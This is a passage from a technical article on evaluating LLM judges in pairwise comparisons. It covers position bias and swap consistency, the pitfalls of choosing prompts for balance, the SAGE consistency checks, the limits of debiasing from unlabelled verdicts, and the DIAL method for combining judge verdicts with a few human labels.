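| Slot share close to one half, narrow interval | The judge has no large net lean on these pairs | Its consistency and its agreement with humans |
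| Low swap consistency C | Agreement in a single order can't exceed (1 + C)/2 | Whether the stable verdicts are right |
| High swap consistency | Order rarely matters | Whether the judge rewards length, style or quality |
| High agreement on a random human sample | The judge matches these raters on this kind of pair, within the interval | Its agreement on other tasks and systems |

A clear skew proves that the judge has a fault, but how far it limits agreement with humans depends on the end of the rate's confidence interval nearest to one half. If a judge picks the first slot on 21 of 29 randomised pairs, that end is 54%, so agreement can be at most 96%. With the same share over 2,400 independent pairs, that end would be about 71% and the maximum agreement 79%.

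### When balance becomes the objective

Balance is a poor objective for choosing prompts because a prompt can make the judge's verdicts more even without making them better. Three invented prompts illustrate this. The swap consistencies assume that when the judge picks the same slot in both orders under the second or third prompt, it always picks the first slot.

| Prompt | Slot share | Swap consistency | Agreement with humans |
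|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Good judge with a lean | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Broken judge | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

Choosing the most balanced prompt means choosing the coin flip, the worst of the three. If the user had tried only the other two prompts, the same rule would have picked the better one. The rule can therefore seem reliable as long as the alternatives are badly skewed, as ZEPO's starting prompts were.

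Choosing by swap consistency would pick the good judge here, but it would fail if the user added a prompt that always prefers the longer answer, because that prompt would have perfect swap consistency.

Searching for the most even prompt also means selecting partly on chance. Suppose a user tests 25 prompts on 100 pairs each, and every prompt has a true slot share of 0.60. Random error alone will make the most even prompt appear to have a share of about 0.50, so the user would believe the search had removed the lean when it had changed nothing. Testing that prompt on a fresh set of pairs would reveal the mistake.

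Using balance as a limit is safer. A user could reject prompts with a skew well above 0.10 and choose among the rest with human labels. In the example, this removes the broken judge, and 100 labels are more than enough to distinguish an agreement of 0.50 from one of 0.78. In the shifted-threshold model, a skew of 0.10 lowers this judge's agreement by only about 2 points, so prompts within the limit lose little agreement to skew.

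Ahmad and colleagues reach a similar view of balancing the example verdicts in a judge's prompt. Their judge still made errors on individual answers after balancing, so they recommend combining it with human validation on each new kind of data.

### The slot check after swap averaging

After swap averaging, the slot share of the final verdicts is one half for every judge, ties aside, because the winning answer appears once in each slot. The share therefore can't show whether a judge favors one slot. Any such preference is still visible in the raw verdicts, so a user should compute the slot share and swap consistency before averaging.

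Repeated voting in random order can hide a lock more completely. *The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends a majority vote over at least ten runs. In its data, an 11-run vote matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a single run. But if the judge locks on the first slot for a pair, the answer that comes first more often wins the vote. With 11 runs, one answer always comes first more often, so the result looks like a real preference. An equal number of runs in each order would produce a tie and expose the lock.

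The study calls a verdict incorrect when it differs from the majority over 50 runs. But those runs all come from the same judge, so more runs bring a verdict closer to what that judge usually prefers, which may not be what humans prefer.

### Other checks that need no labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, which tests whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, which takes 19,500 judgments and costs less than $7 with a cheap model. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

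SAGE has two scores. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after a swap, which equals 1 minus swap consistency. Total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. It also covers transitivity, the rule that a judge who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z.

Feng and colleagues compared both scores with the error rates of 13 judges on labelled benchmarks.

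| Score | Spearman correlation with errors, LLMBar | Spearman correlation with errors, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-pair instability | 0.802 | 0.890 |
| Total order violation | 0.791 | 0.879 |

These relations are much stronger than the one between skew and human agreement on MT-Bench. But with 13 judges, the 95% interval around 0.802 still runs from about 0.45 to 0.94. The judges also range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so differences in general ability probably contribute to this correlation, as they do to the one with skew.

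SAGE's transitivity test adds little to its swap test. If a judge's verdict on a pair changes when the answers are swapped, no ranking fits both verdicts and at least one must be changed, so the violation score is at least 15 times the instability score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's instability score on the easy questions is 0.072, so its violation score must be at least 1.08. The published score is 1.091. Swap failures account for at least 88% of the violation score for all 13 judges on both versions.

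Feng and colleagues argue that a violation score sets a lower limit on a judge's errors, because a correct set of verdicts can't contradict itself. The argument holds when the answers have a true ranking, but the score doesn't set an upper limit on errors. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer has perfect scores on both measures.

They also gave 50 of the questions to 20 graduate students and found an instability of 0.332 on the hard version, compared with 0.250 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on all the questions. They conclude that human labels may not be a reliable standard. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figure includes disagreement between people, whereas the same model judged both orders.

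Repeating the same question is a much weaker check than swapping the answers. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the scores with the average score from nine human raters.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with humans | Average overscoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
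| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge agreed less with humans and overscored more. Noise in the human scores can't explain the weak correlations, because the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. The answers came from a very weak model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so the correlations may not apply to better answers. But Norman and colleagues, using much stronger judges, also found that repeatability did not predict agreement on MT-Bench.

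Some biases can't be measured from unlabelled comparisons, however many a user collects. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2026) proves this for a model in which an answer's apparent quality is θ + cx, where θ is its true quality, x is a feature such as length, and c is the judge's preference for that feature. If θ rises by δx for every answer and c falls by δ, every predicted verdict stays the same. The verdicts therefore can't show whether the judge likes long answers or the long answers are better. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

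The slot effect doesn't have this problem, because an answer can be moved to the other slot without changing its quality. An experimenter can do something similar for length by writing a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. The alternative is to use a few trusted labels. With at least ten, the researchers' test of whether to correct for a feature approved no harmful corrections in 6,000 decisions. However, they can only say that the true rate of such mistakes is probably below 6%.

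### Combining swapped verdicts with a few human labels

*DIAL*, the method of Cai and colleagues, uses cheap LLM verdicts for what they can measure and human comparisons for the rest. It works in three steps:

1. For each judge, it estimates a quality score for every system and a constant lean towards one slot. This requires some pairs in both orders, or a suitable loop of comparisons in different orders.
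2. It finds the pattern of quality scores that the judges share.
3. It uses human comparisons to estimate how closely human preferences follow that pattern.

Modelling a judge's position bias is different from averaging its results over both answer orders. Averaging weakens some of a biased judge's preferences more than others, so the averaged results generally no longer fit a single set of quality scores.

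The last step reduces the number of human labels needed. Ranking N systems from human comparisons alone means estimating N − 1 numbers, while the simplest version of *DIAL* estimates one. With n human comparisons, the expected excess error is about (N − 1)/(2n) using human comparisons alone and 1/(2n) using *DIAL*, a 19-fold difference for 20 chatbots.

This holds only if humans follow the judges' shared pattern. If they don't, the method has an additional error Δ that more human labels can't remove. For 20 chatbots, it beats human labels alone only while nΔ is below 9, where n is the number of human comparisons. If Δ is 0.01, that means fewer than 900 comparisons. An adaptive version therefore lets the human comparisons change the shared pattern, and weights the LLM verdicts by how well the result predicts held-out human comparisons.

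Cai and colleagues tested *DIAL* on 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. Using verdicts from all 21 judges, it produced rankings that agreed well with held-out human rankings, even with few human labels. The human-only method needed 800 comparisons before it gave finite scores in every trial. When the researchers showed 95% of the pairs in one order only, methods that ignored the order did much worse, while *DIAL* remained stable.

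These results concern rankings of whole systems, where errors on individual pairs can average out. A user who relies on single verdicts, for example to choose which answer to show a customer, still needs human labels on that kind of pair.
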